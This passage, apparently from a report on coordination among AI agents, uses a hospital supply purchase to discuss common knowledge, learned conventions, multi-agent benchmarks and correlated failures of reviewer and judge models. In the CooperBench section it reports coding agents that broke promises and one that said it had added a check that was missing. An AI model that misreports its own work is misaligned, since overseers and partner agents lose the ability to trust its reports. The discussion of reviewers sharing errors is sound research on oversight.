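| Both choose Wednesday | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both choose Tuesday | −1 each | 2 each |
| Only one chooses Tuesday | −3 for that agent, 0 for the other | −3 for that agent, 0 for the other |

In an urgent week, the seller's mail program notifies the carrier's, which automatically acknowledges the message. The two programs keep acknowledging each other's messages until one is lost. One per cent of messages are lost, so the programs send 100 on average. Each agent sees only how many messages its own program has sent.

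If it were common knowledge that the week was urgent, both agents could choose Tuesday, and neither would gain by switching. With the mail programs, two rational agents never do:

1. In an ordinary week, the seller's agent chooses Wednesday, which is better for it whatever the carrier's agent does.
2. If the carrier's agent has received nothing, the chance that the week is ordinary is over 99 per cent. It expects the seller's agent to choose Wednesday, so it does the same.
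3. Suppose the seller's agent has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message or the reply went missing. The first is slightly more likely (50.25 per cent), because there is a reply to lose only if the message arrived. In that case the carrier's agent chooses Wednesday, by step 2. Choosing Tuesday is therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3, or about −0.51, while Wednesday is worth at least 0.
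4. The same calculation applies to a carrier's agent that has sent one message, then to a seller's agent that has sent two, and so on.

After 50 messages each, both agents know that the week is urgent, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still choose Wednesday. The argument holds only if each agent trusts the other to follow the reasoning to the end, which people rarely do, but programs might.

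Fewer acknowledgements would help. If the seller's program sent one message and the carrier's program never replied, the seller's agent would be 99 per cent sure that the message had arrived. As long as the carrier's agent acts on the message, choosing Tuesday is then worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 3 = 1.95 to the seller's agent, so both agents can choose it. *Coordination in an Email Game Without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003) presents another solution, in which a mediator informs both players. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can coordinate with only mutual knowledge.

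### Ann and Bob

The difficulties so far come from messages that may be late or missing. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, identified one that doesn't depend on communication. They use "assume" in a special sense: a person assumes only their strongest belief, the one that implies all their others. If all Bob believes about Ann is that she is asleep in Paris, then that is what he assumes. He believes that she is in Paris but doesn't assume it, because he also believes that she is asleep.

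Their paradox is about a sentence that can never be true:

"Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

Let S stand for "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". The sentence then means that Ann believes Bob's assumption is S. Is S true?

- **Suppose S is true.** S describes Ann's own belief, so in her view S is right. But she thinks that S is what Bob assumes, so in her view Bob's assumption is right. She therefore doesn't believe that it is wrong, and S is false.
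- **Suppose S is false.** Ann doesn't hold the belief that S describes, so in her view S is wrong. But she thinks that S is what Bob assumes, so she believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, and S is true.

This informal version relies on Ann knowing her own beliefs, but the formal proof does not. The proof gives each person a set of possible states, and in each state that person considers some of the other's states possible. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She assumes it if the states she considers possible are exactly those in which it is true. The proof replaces S with a statement D about Ann's state: in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, he considers her state impossible.

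Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then, in every state of Bob that she considers possible, Bob considers possible exactly the states of Ann in which D is true.

- If D is true of Ann's state, every Bob she considers possible has ruled her state out. But each of these Bobs allows all the states in which D is true, including hers.
- If D is false of Ann's state, at least one Bob she considers possible has not ruled it out. But he allows only states in which D is true, so D must be true of hers.

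The first case depends on the word "all" and the second on "no others". If Bob merely believed D, he could rule out some states in which D is true, and the first contradiction would disappear.

### What the theorem rules out

Brandenburger and Keisler call a model of two people's beliefs complete for a language if each person can assume every statement about the other that is expressible in the language and true in at least one state. They prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which can combine statements about the states with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". So if Ann and Bob can use the same language as the analyst who models them, at least one of them can think about some statement but never assume it. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, traces this to the kind of self-reference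 in Russell's paradox about sets. On Yamada's analysis, if Ann's beliefs are consistent, she cannot believe that Bob assumes a certain statement D, even if she is unaware of what she believes.

Brandenburger and Keisler construct three kinds of model that the theorem does not rule out. In the first, each person can believe every possible statement about the other, though not assume it. In the second, one person can assume everything about the other, but the other cannot do the same. The third kind is complete for a language without "not".

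The hospital can therefore list what its agent relies on despite this result, since a list of delivery times and quantities contains nothing like D. The result would rule out modelling every strongest belief that two agents could hold about each other, if the agents could express as much as the people modelling them.

### Coordinating without full common knowledge

Companies complete purchases every day, so common knowledge can't be as necessary as it seems from the generals' problem. The generals have trouble partly because they start without a plan. If they had agreed last week to attack at dawn on Friday, they would not need the messenger. Halpern and Moses note that people can have common knowledge by belonging to a community. For example, licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red light means. The equivalent for computers is information that a designer builds into them before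 they join the system.

If a published protocol states that an order binds the buyer as soon as the seller's agent receives the acceptance, the three companies' agents don't have to establish that rule through messages. This works only if every company's agent follows the same version of the protocol. The protocol also doesn't show whether a particular acceptance arrived.

Approximate common knowledge is enough for many other purposes. Suppose every message arrives within five minutes and the two agents' clocks differ by at most one minute. If a message is marked as sent at 10:00, then when its own clock reads 10:06, each agent knows that the message was sent, knows that the other knows this at 10:06 on the other's clock, and so on. Halpern and Moses call this timestamped common knowledge. They also define a version in which everyone learns a fact within a fixed interval, which suits actions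 that must happen close together, and another in which everyone learns it eventually. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) revises the definition of common knowledge itself, so that it no longer has to arise for everyone at the same moment.

These versions still need messages to arrive. When messages can go missing, the agents have to settle for a high probability that they will arrive. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that three copies all fail is one in a million. In a network outage, the failures would not be independent.

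Agents can even safely act as if something were common knowledge when it isn't. According to Halpern and Moses, this is reasonable if nothing the agents ever observe could contradict the assumption. For example, children who hear their father speak a fraction of a second apart can reason as if they had all heard him at once.

### How many levels the purchase needs

Most steps in the purchase need only one or two levels.

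| Step | What the acting agent needs to know | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent sends loading instructions. | The buyer's agent accepted. | 1 |
| The buyer's agent stops looking for other suppliers. | The seller's agent knows that the buyer's agent accepted. | 2 |
| The seller's agent refuses to sell the same boxes to someone else. | The buyer's agent knows that the seller's agent has the acceptance, so it won't order elsewhere. | 3 |
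| The buyer's agent pays. | The carrier's agent reported a delivery. | 1 |
| The seller's agent complains of late payment. | The buyer's agent has the delivery report. | 2 |

The second row shows a gap in the purchase protocol. After accepting, the buyer's agent can't confirm that the seller's agent got the acceptance until it receives the delivery report. But the report may come at 11:00 on Friday, an hour before the hospital needs the gloves and too late to find another supplier. The protocol should therefore require the seller's agent to acknowledge the acceptance on Monday.

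The third row would need an acknowledgement of that acknowledgement if not for the rule that an order binds the buyer on receipt. If the buyer's agent orders elsewhere because the seller's acknowledgement is lost, the hospital must still pay for the gloves the seller delivers. The hospital bears the cost of the misunderstanding, so the seller's agent doesn't need to know what the buyer's agent knows.

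A buyer's agent can use a timeout to decide what to do next, but not to work out what happened. Suppose the agent accepts a quote at 11:30 and has received no acknowledgement when the quote expires at 12:05. Either the acceptance or the acknowledgement may have been lost, so the seller may or may not think there is an order. The agent should resend the acceptance with the same order number well before 12:05, since a duplicate does no harm, and ask a person to phone the seller if there is still no reply.

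The Wednesday collection looks most like the coordinated attack, since the van and the boxes must be in the same place, but the two sides don't have to act simultaneously. The boxes can wait at the warehouse from noon, and the van can come at any time before five. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) proves that agents who must act simultaneously need common knowledge of the conditions for acting, so the proof doesn't apply here. If one side fails to turn up, the result is a wasted trip.

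Keeping the number of levels low matters more when the agents run on language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark by Agashe and colleagues in which such agents coordinated well when they could decide based on their surroundings, but poorly when they had to reason about a partner's beliefs and intentions. Newer models may do better, but the hospital can't see how the seller's agent reasons. Asking for an explicit acknowledgement is easier than finding out whether that agent can infer what the hospital's agent is waiting for.

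## Assumptions that agents learn without stating them

The hospital's agent may expect an acknowledgement simply because it always got one in training. Suppose the hospital trains it on thousands of simulated purchases from one seller's agent, which acknowledges every acceptance within a minute. The hospital's agent learns to order elsewhere after two minutes of silence. This works until the hospital buys gloves from a supplier whose agent sends acknowledgements every half hour. The hospital's agent then orders the gloves again from another supplier, and the hospital has to pay for both deliveries.

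Nobody wrote the two-minute rule; the agent learned it in training. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly adjusts an agent's behaviour so that it earns more reward. If every partner in training behaves the same way, an agent that relies on that behaviour earns at least as much as one that checks for it, and often more, because checking takes time. Training therefore fits the agent to its partners. The result is a large set of numbers that determine how the agent responds to what it observes, and none of them is labelled "sellers reply within a minute".

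### Two levers

For example, suppose two agents each pull the left or the right lever, without communicating, and each earns a point if they pull the same one. Boutilier (1996), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, analyses simple learners in a game of this form. Each agent counts how often its partner has made each choice, starting each count at one. It then matches its partner's more frequent choice, or picks at random if the counts are equal.

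If both agents start with left, each has counted two lefts and one right, so both keep pulling left forever. If one starts with left and the other with right, each switches to match the other, and they fail to match again. Their counts are then level, so they pick at random again. They eventually agree, but only chance determines which lever they agree on.

In self-play, one training program controls both agents, and the designer usually stops the learning before deployment. Agents trained together this way earn the full point per round in the two-lever game. Agents from two separate training runs match only if both runs settled on the same lever, which happens half the time. Otherwise they score nothing in every round. Boutilier's learners keep counting, so they could recover, but slowly. Two agents with 100 rounds of practice on opposite levers would fail to match 100 times in a row before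 their counts were level.

The levers could stand for the two loading doors of the seller's warehouse. If the seller's and carrier's agents trained together, they always send the boxes and the van to the same door. The companies may not realise that their agents follow a convention, which would need to be passed on when the seller changes carriers.

### Other-Play and Hanabi

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied agents that train separately and must cooperate the first time they meet. In one game, two agents score only if they pull the same lever out of ten. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained through self-play settle on one of the nine, so two that trained separately match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever, the only one they can tell apart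 from the rest without labels.

Other-Play changes the aim of training so that agents find this lever. Ordinary self-play looks for the two strategies, π₁ and π₂, with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play relabels the second agent's game at random, using only relabellings φ that leave the rules unchanged, and looks for the strategies with the highest average:

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

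Other-Play randomly swaps the 1-point levers, which leaves the rules unchanged, so an agent that always pulls the third lever meets a partner that pulls any of the nine with equal probability. It never swaps the 0.9 lever with another, because that would change the game, so agents that pull the 0.9 lever always match. Other-Play does not help in the two-lever game, because nothing distinguishes the levers.

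The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The players try to lay out cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and three misplays end the game. Agents can attach private meanings to hints. One self-play agent used a hint of a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

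Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and had each pair from the same method play 10,000 games. Two of the methods also required the agent to predict whether each of its cards was safe to play.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
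| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Anyone who tested these agents only with their training partners would have found the four methods equally good.

Other-Play treats the colours as interchangeable, so it removes conventions that depend on a particular colour but can't remove those that treat all colours alike. For example, one agent trained with it used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

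Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent from earlier work. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. This self-play agent had done much better with agents it had not trained with than those in the first row of the table, scoring 20.99 with agents whose training differed from its own only in the random starting point. That score was evidently a poor guide to how it would do with people.

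Using Other-Play also means assuming that the partner's designer used it too. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing with a partner that pulls any other lever. A seller who trained its agent with Other-Play would be relying on the carrier's training method, which the seller cannot inspect.

### Overcooked and human partners

Programs trained largely by self-play have beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games, but they do badly as partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) explains the difference with two small games. In both, the agent plays as if the human will make the best move, and the human makes a worse one. In the competitive game, the agent gets 7 points instead of the 3 it expected. In the cooperative game, both players get 1 point instead of the 8 the agent expected.

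They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. Self-play agents did very well in five kitchens when paired with copies of themselves, but far worse when paired with a program that imitated human players. Agents trained alongside a separate imitation of human play did much better with that program. In a study with 60 people, these agents scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two.

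The self-play agents' assumptions showed in how they moved. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Some people learned to anticipate this and stay out of the way. A partner who adapts can therefore hide an agent's assumptions during a trial, which may be why the gap was smaller with real people than with the program.

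Carroll and colleagues also tried training agents with a population of partners, and saw the same kinds of failure. The partners all had the same network design and learned by playing one another, so they may not have differed in the ways that mattered. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a method for the same game that varies both the partners and the kitchens during training. It outscored earlier methods when paired with separately trained agents and with imitations of human players, and its developers also tested it with 73 people. More variety weakens the learned assumption from "my partner plays like this one" to "my partner plays like one of these", but does not remove it.

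### Taking hints literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tries to stop agents from relying on conventions. When an agent works out what cards it might hold, it treats its partner's earlier moves as if they had been chosen at random, so it learns from a hint of "red" only which cards are red. In Hanabi, the resulting "level 1" agent plays more cards whose colour and number it knows than other agents do. However, it gives so many hints that it often runs low on them, and the game isn't designed for such literal play.

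Training can then continue to a second level, where the agent interprets earlier moves as if a level 1 agent had made them. Level 1 agents prefer some hints to others, depending on how likely each is to give the partner a playable card. A level 2 agent can therefore learn something from which hint its partner chose, and conventions begin to form again. These conventions become more elaborate at higher levels, but separately trained agents should arrive at similar ones because they develop from a fixed starting point rather than from accidents of training.

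These levels have since become a benchmark for measuring conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, point out that a lower score after a change of partners shows that a convention existed, but not what it was. In Hanabi, anyone can use the hints and the visible cards to calculate the exact probability that a play will fail. If players succeed more often than this predicts, the difference measures how much they rely on conventions. By this measure, people do no better than level 2 agents on the conventions that both people and the trained agents use. The method requires exact odds, which nobody knows for a glove delivery.

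*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) adapts such games for language-model agents. In its lever game, the agents can't know beforehand what the signals mean, but the meanings stay fixed long enough for them to learn. It also revises a toy version of Hanabi. The original had only one best strategy, which each agent could find alone, so success would not have shown that they could coordinate. The revised version has two equally good conventions and a safe option for an agent that can't tell which one its partner follows.

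### Success without a shared meaning

A perfect score does not show that two agents understand each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents invent a code for a simple task. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver can't see the light, so it uses the signal to decide whether to open or close a switch. Each colour has one correct action, and both agents gain a point if the receiver takes it or lose a point if it doesn't. Neither agent knows which action goes with which colour, and the sender never sees what the receiver did. The agents take turns in the two roles.

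Suppose the switch should be opened on red and closed on green, and two agents, A and B, settle on the signals X and Y as follows.

| Sender and receiver | Red light | Green light |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | A sends X, B opens | A sends Y, B closes |
| B to A | B sends Y, A opens | B sends X, A closes |

Every exchange succeeds, yet A sends X for red and B sends X for green. If A received its own signal, it would take the wrong action. Neither agent can notice this mismatch, because neither knows the right action for each colour. If A assumes that B interprets signals as A does, A will conclude that closing the switch is the right action for red.

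Suppose a third agent, C, joins them. C receives X from A when the light is red and from B when the light is green. C's response depends only on the signal, not the sender, so it cannot be right both times.

Kondylidis and colleagues ran each of their experiments 1,000 times. In the table below, an exchange counts as understood if the sender would have taken the same action as the receiver.

| Agents in training | Reward after training | Exchanges understood | Change of partners | Reward after the change |
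|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three, with one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | The separated pair meets | 0.71 |

The rewards in the last column were measured after another 10,000 rounds of learning, so the agents had plenty of time to adapt. On this scale, a reward of 0.80 means that 90 per cent of exchanges succeed. Pairs that already shared a code generally adapted well, and most of the loss in average reward came from pairs without a shared code.

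Three agents that all interact with one another avoid the problem because each receives signals from two others and can respond correctly to both only if they use the signals in the same way. This applies to every pair, so all three must share one code. Having more than two agents is not enough by itself. When four agents were trained in two groups of two, with each agent interacting only with members of the other group, they had the same problem once members of the same group began to interact.

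Language-model agents start with a vocabulary learned from human writing, so they are unlikely to reverse the meanings of "red" and "green", but they could still do so with a code that has no standard definition. If the seller's and carrier's agents have worked out their own use of a "priority" field, a thousand on-time collections are consistent with two different interpretations of it. Testing both agents with a third agent would be a better check than observing more collections by the same pair.

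### Coding agents in pairs

Language-model agents can also fail when working with copies of themselves. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies of the program, could message each other at any time, and could take up to 100 actions each. A pair succeeded if its changes could be merged and the result passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent tried to add both features.

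| Model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved in pairs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 27% |

Adding up the columns gives a fall of 46 per cent. The paper reports falls of 30 per cent in its abstract, about 50 per cent for the leading models, and 41 per cent in an appendix that adjusts for difficulty. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent for two agents to 30 per cent for four, which suggests that larger groups do even worse.

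Messages did little to help agents complete tasks. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, but pairs that could send messages solved 17.1 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 17.6 per cent for pairs that could not. Messages did reduce conflicting edits. In one task, two agents adding options to the same function exchanged ten messages and agreed on which lines each would edit, but one reported the wrong default value for an option and the other never questioned it. The instructions may have encouraged this focus on lines, because they told agents to prevent merge conflicts by sharing exact line numbers. However, Khatua and colleagues found that rewording the instructions helped only slightly.

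They read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each to one of three causes:

- **Expectation (42 per cent).** An agent had clearly described its work, but its partner proceeded as if that work did not exist. In one run, both agents announced compatible plans, and one then wrote its code as if the other's would not be there.
- **Commitment (32 per cent).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check on particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program.
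- **Communication (26 per cent).** The agents failed to exchange information that they needed. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

Fifty runs are too few to be confident of the order, and assigning each run a single cause takes judgement. Khatua and colleagues note that Cemri and colleagues (2025) also found misalignment between agents to be a major category in MAST, an earlier classification of failures in multi-agent systems.

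These failures differ from those in Hanabi, where self-play agents did almost perfectly with the partners they had trained with and badly with others. In CooperBench, both agents in a pair ran on the same model and still failed, so private conventions that a partner doesn't share can't be the explanation. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models learned in training to require evidence they can observe and to distrust claims they can't verify. If they are right, the models learned to assume that whatever they can't see hasn't happened. This is sensible for a model that deals with one user, who may be trying to mislead it. But an agent in CooperBench can't see its partner's copy of the program, so it has to act on what its partner reports.

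Making specific agreements and confirming them may be a partial remedy. The successful pairs tended to do this, for example by agreeing on which agent would edit which lines. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents also send each other short pieces of evidence, such as the exact first line of a function they have written.

Newer models have overtaken all five of these, so the success rates are probably out of date. Better programming skill may still not close the gap between solo and paired work. MiniMax-M2 solved far more tasks alone than either Qwen model, but lost the largest share of its successes when it worked in pairs.

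### Contracts written before training

Another approach is to decide, before training starts, what each agent may rely on. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) does this with contracts that pair assumptions with guarantees, like those used in software. Its main example is a maze in which a king, knight and rook that move as in chess must step on coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne.

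The designer first draws the team's task as a state machine, with events such as pressing the yellow plate in place of messages. The method gives every occurrence of an event its own label. On one route, the team must press the yellow plate twice. The first time, only the knight can reach it, by jumping over walls. The second time, the rook has to press it while the knight stands on the blue plate. Separate labels let different agents take the two jobs.

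Each labelled event then gets its own small state machine, whose three states record whether the event is needed later, needed now, or no longer needed. Klukas and Neary prove that these machines, run together, reproduce the original task exactly. A contract covers one or more events and specifies how they fit into the rest of the task, how long each may take, how likely each must be to succeed, and which event comes next.

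An agent trains on one event at a time while the others stay idle. It must be able to start from any situation that the earlier events could leave behind. If S is the set of those situations, the agent meets its contract for an event when:

lowest value over s in S of Pr(event happens within the time limit, starting from s) ≥ required probability

The set S defines what the agent may assume, and the event is what it guarantees. Its partners don't act during its training, so it has little opportunity to adapt to their habits. Because the requirement covers the worst starting situation, the designer can combine the contracts. If six events must happen in order and each occurs with probability at least 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.94.

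The method also decides which agent should handle each event. It estimates how often each agent succeeds at each event, assigns the events, gives more training to the agents that fall furthest short, and repeats. In one run of the maze, the king reached the first yellow plate in only 1 per cent of tests, so the program switched to another route. On that route, it passed two of the events to the knight and one to the rook, and the team reached the throne in the single run recorded. Any agent that meets a contract can take over an event without the others being retrained, provided the new set of assignments is possible.

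On three other small grid games, the method succeeded in all its final tests across five training runs per game. But its estimates are less strict than the contracts. Each estimate comes from 128 trials with randomly chosen starting situations, which may miss the worst one, and Klukas and Neary say that the estimates are not certified bounds.

The method also assumes that idle agents do not interfere with the acting agent. This is true in the maze, where pieces can share a square and a piece with nothing to do stays where it is. It would rarely be true of the glove purchase, because while the carrier's agent arranges Wednesday's collection, the seller's agent is still selling from the same stock and other hospitals are booking space in the same van. Klukas and Neary list removing this assumption as future work, along with allowing several events to proceed at once.

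The three companies would also have to agree on the state machine before any of them trained an agent. If the hospital buys an agent that is already trained, it can still write a contract and test the agent against it. Passing would show that the agent can do the job from the situations tested, but the agent could depend on something that was the same in all those situations.

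## The assumption that agents fail independently

No test covers every situation, so the hospital might add a second agent to review each order before the buyer's agent sends it. Suppose each agent makes a mistake on 10 per cent of orders. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer misses a tenth of the faulty orders, and 1 per cent of all orders go out wrong. If both agents make mistakes on exactly the same orders, the reviewer catches nothing, and 10 per cent go out wrong.

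Each agent's own record looks the same in both cases. Anyone who multiplies 10 per cent by 10 per cent assumes that the agents fail independently, so that a failure by one makes a failure by the other neither more nor less likely. For two agents with the same failure rate q, the chance that both fail is:

q² + ρ × q(1 − q)

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

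### Optimistic for reviewers, cautious for chains

A review succeeds if at least one of its two agents gets the order right, while a purchase succeeds only if the buyer's, seller's and carrier's agents all succeed. The table shows both cases for two agents that each succeed 90 per cent of the time.

| | If independent | If failures coincide | Error from assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 1% fail | 10% fail | Too optimistic |
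| Both must succeed | 81% succeed | 90% succeed | Too cautious |

When two agents tend to fail on the same orders, more orders have two failures, so the reviewer misses more errors. But fewer orders have any failure, which helps when both agents must succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that for two agents, multiplying the individual rates gives a result that is off by the same amount in both cases, here 9 percentage points. Multiplying success rates along a chain, as their original framework did, therefore underestimates the reliability of two agents whose failures tend to coincide. But multiplying failure rates to justify a reviewer is dangerous, because it underestimates how often both agents fail.

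### Bounds that need no assumption

The lower limit that Bensalem and colleagues used for the care robot's three layers works for any number of agents, however their failures are related, and there is an upper limit too. For m agents with success rates p₁ to pₘ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ probability that all succeed ≤ lowest single success rate

If four agents each succeed on 75 per cent of orders and fail independently, all four succeed on 0.75⁴, or 31.6 per cent, of orders. Without independence, that share can be anywhere from 0 to 75 per cent. It is 0 if each agent fails on a different quarter of the orders, because every order then has one failure, and 75 per cent if all four fail on the same quarter.

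The lower limit is more useful for reliable agents. If four agents each succeed 90 per cent of the time, all four succeed together at least 60 per cent of the time, not far below the 65.6 per cent expected if they fail independently. But the limit is zero whenever the average success rate of m agents is 1 − 1/m or less, so ten agents must average more than 90 per cent to get any guarantee.

### An experiment with 18,000 missions

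In August 2026 Bhardwaj and colleagues reported a test of how far real agents are from failing independently. They recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main results. In each mission, one agent did its part of a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit, then handed over to a second agent. Ordinary code, not a language model, scored both. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on one of three models, each tested in 6,000 missions.

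| Second agent's model | First failed | Second failed | Both expected to fail if independent | Both failed | Both failed, out of missions where either did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% |

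When both agents were copies of the same model, the second agent failed 92 per cent of the missions that the first had failed and 1.4 per cent of the others.

The last column misleadingly makes a different vendor look worse than the same one, because Ministral 8B is a weaker model that often failed alone. The team therefore compared odds ratios too, which adjust for how often each agent fails. An odds ratio divides the odds that the second agent fails after the first fails by the odds that it fails after the first succeeds. The ratios were about 780 for the same model, 130 for the same vendor and 110 for a different vendor. The team had predicted a fall at both steps. The ratio for the same model is significantly higher than each of the other two, but the difference between those two is not statistically significant.

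The second agent worked from what the first gave it, so a poor handover could explain some of these joint failures, but it can't explain all of them. In smaller tests, agents worked in parallel without seeing each other's output, and their failures were still strongly associated. Changing the model weakened the association, as it had before, while changing the vendor had no consistent effect.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Ministral 8B differs from Mistral Small in ability as well as identity, and the team tested only one substitute from each vendor, all mid-sized. The team chose to emphasise odds ratios after seeing the results, although its preregistered measure also fell significantly between the same-model and different-vendor conditions. The preregistered plan is in the team's own code repository rather than an outside registry.

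The team also wrote the framework, the agents' contracts and the scoring code, and its lead author is affiliated with Qualixar, which develops the accompanying software. This conflict of interest is less worrying for the experiment than for the certification method the team offers as a replacement, because the experiment's main result contradicts an assumption in the team's earlier work.

### Certifying reliability from joint results

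The method relies on measurements of how often groups of agents succeed together. Suppose three agents each succeed on 60 per cent of missions, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5 per cent. The missions the first agent shares with the second and those it shares with the third add up to 93 per cent, but both sets must fit within the 60 per cent on which the first agent succeeds. They therefore overlap on at least 33 per cent of missions, where all three agents succeed. The individual success rates alone would not guarantee that all three ever succeed on the same mission.

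For larger groups, a program does the equivalent calculation. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The program finds the assignment of probabilities to these patterns that fits the measurements and makes it least likely that all four agents succeed. To account for sampling error, it allows any assignment within confidence intervals around the measurements. The result is a lower bound on the probability that all four succeed, which holds with 95 per cent confidence if the missions are independent of one another.

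Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this method to four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions. The success rates of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 24.55 per cent on how often all four would succeed, and adding the success rates of the four possible trios raised it to 41.16 per cent. All four succeeded on 53.3 per cent of missions. An ordinary lower confidence bound on that figure would have been about 50 per cent, so the new method is useful mainly when nobody has run the whole group together.

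Another option is to fit a standard statistical model of how the failures are related, but the results can be badly wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose individual and pairwise success rates all matched such a model, but which all succeeded together less often than the model predicted. The model's floor on the rate of joint success should have been valid in 95 per cent of trials, but it was valid in 36 per cent with 250 missions and in 1 per cent with 2,000. Validity fell because the extra data narrowed the margin of error around an estimate that was still too high.

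The new method avoids that error, but the number of patterns doubles with each added agent, so the method is impractical for a chain of 50. A floor also applies only to the kinds of task, model versions and arrangement of agents that the team tested.

### Other measurements of shared errors

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers from two universities each wrote their own version of the same program without communicating. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a similar conclusion about programs written by twelve language models, though using different models reduced shared failures somewhat.

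The closest evidence on the hospital's reviewer comes from studies of language models as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the models' errors were also correlated on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

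In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models.

The table below uses the formula from the start of this section to show what such correlations would mean for two agents that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The last column is only an illustration, because the tasks differ and a correlation measured at one failure rate may not hold at another.

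| Models compared | Source | Correlation of errors | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model and small open-weight model | Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Ten judges from small open-weight models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Three frontier models from different companies | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 6.0% |
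| Two models from different vendors | Bhardwaj and colleagues | 0.82 | 8.4% |
| Two copies of one model | Bhardwaj and colleagues | 0.92 | 9.2% |

Each additional judge adds less information than the last. A panel of n judges with an average correlation of ρ provides roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. By this measure, Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding any number of similarly correlated judges would never raise that figure above 2.6.

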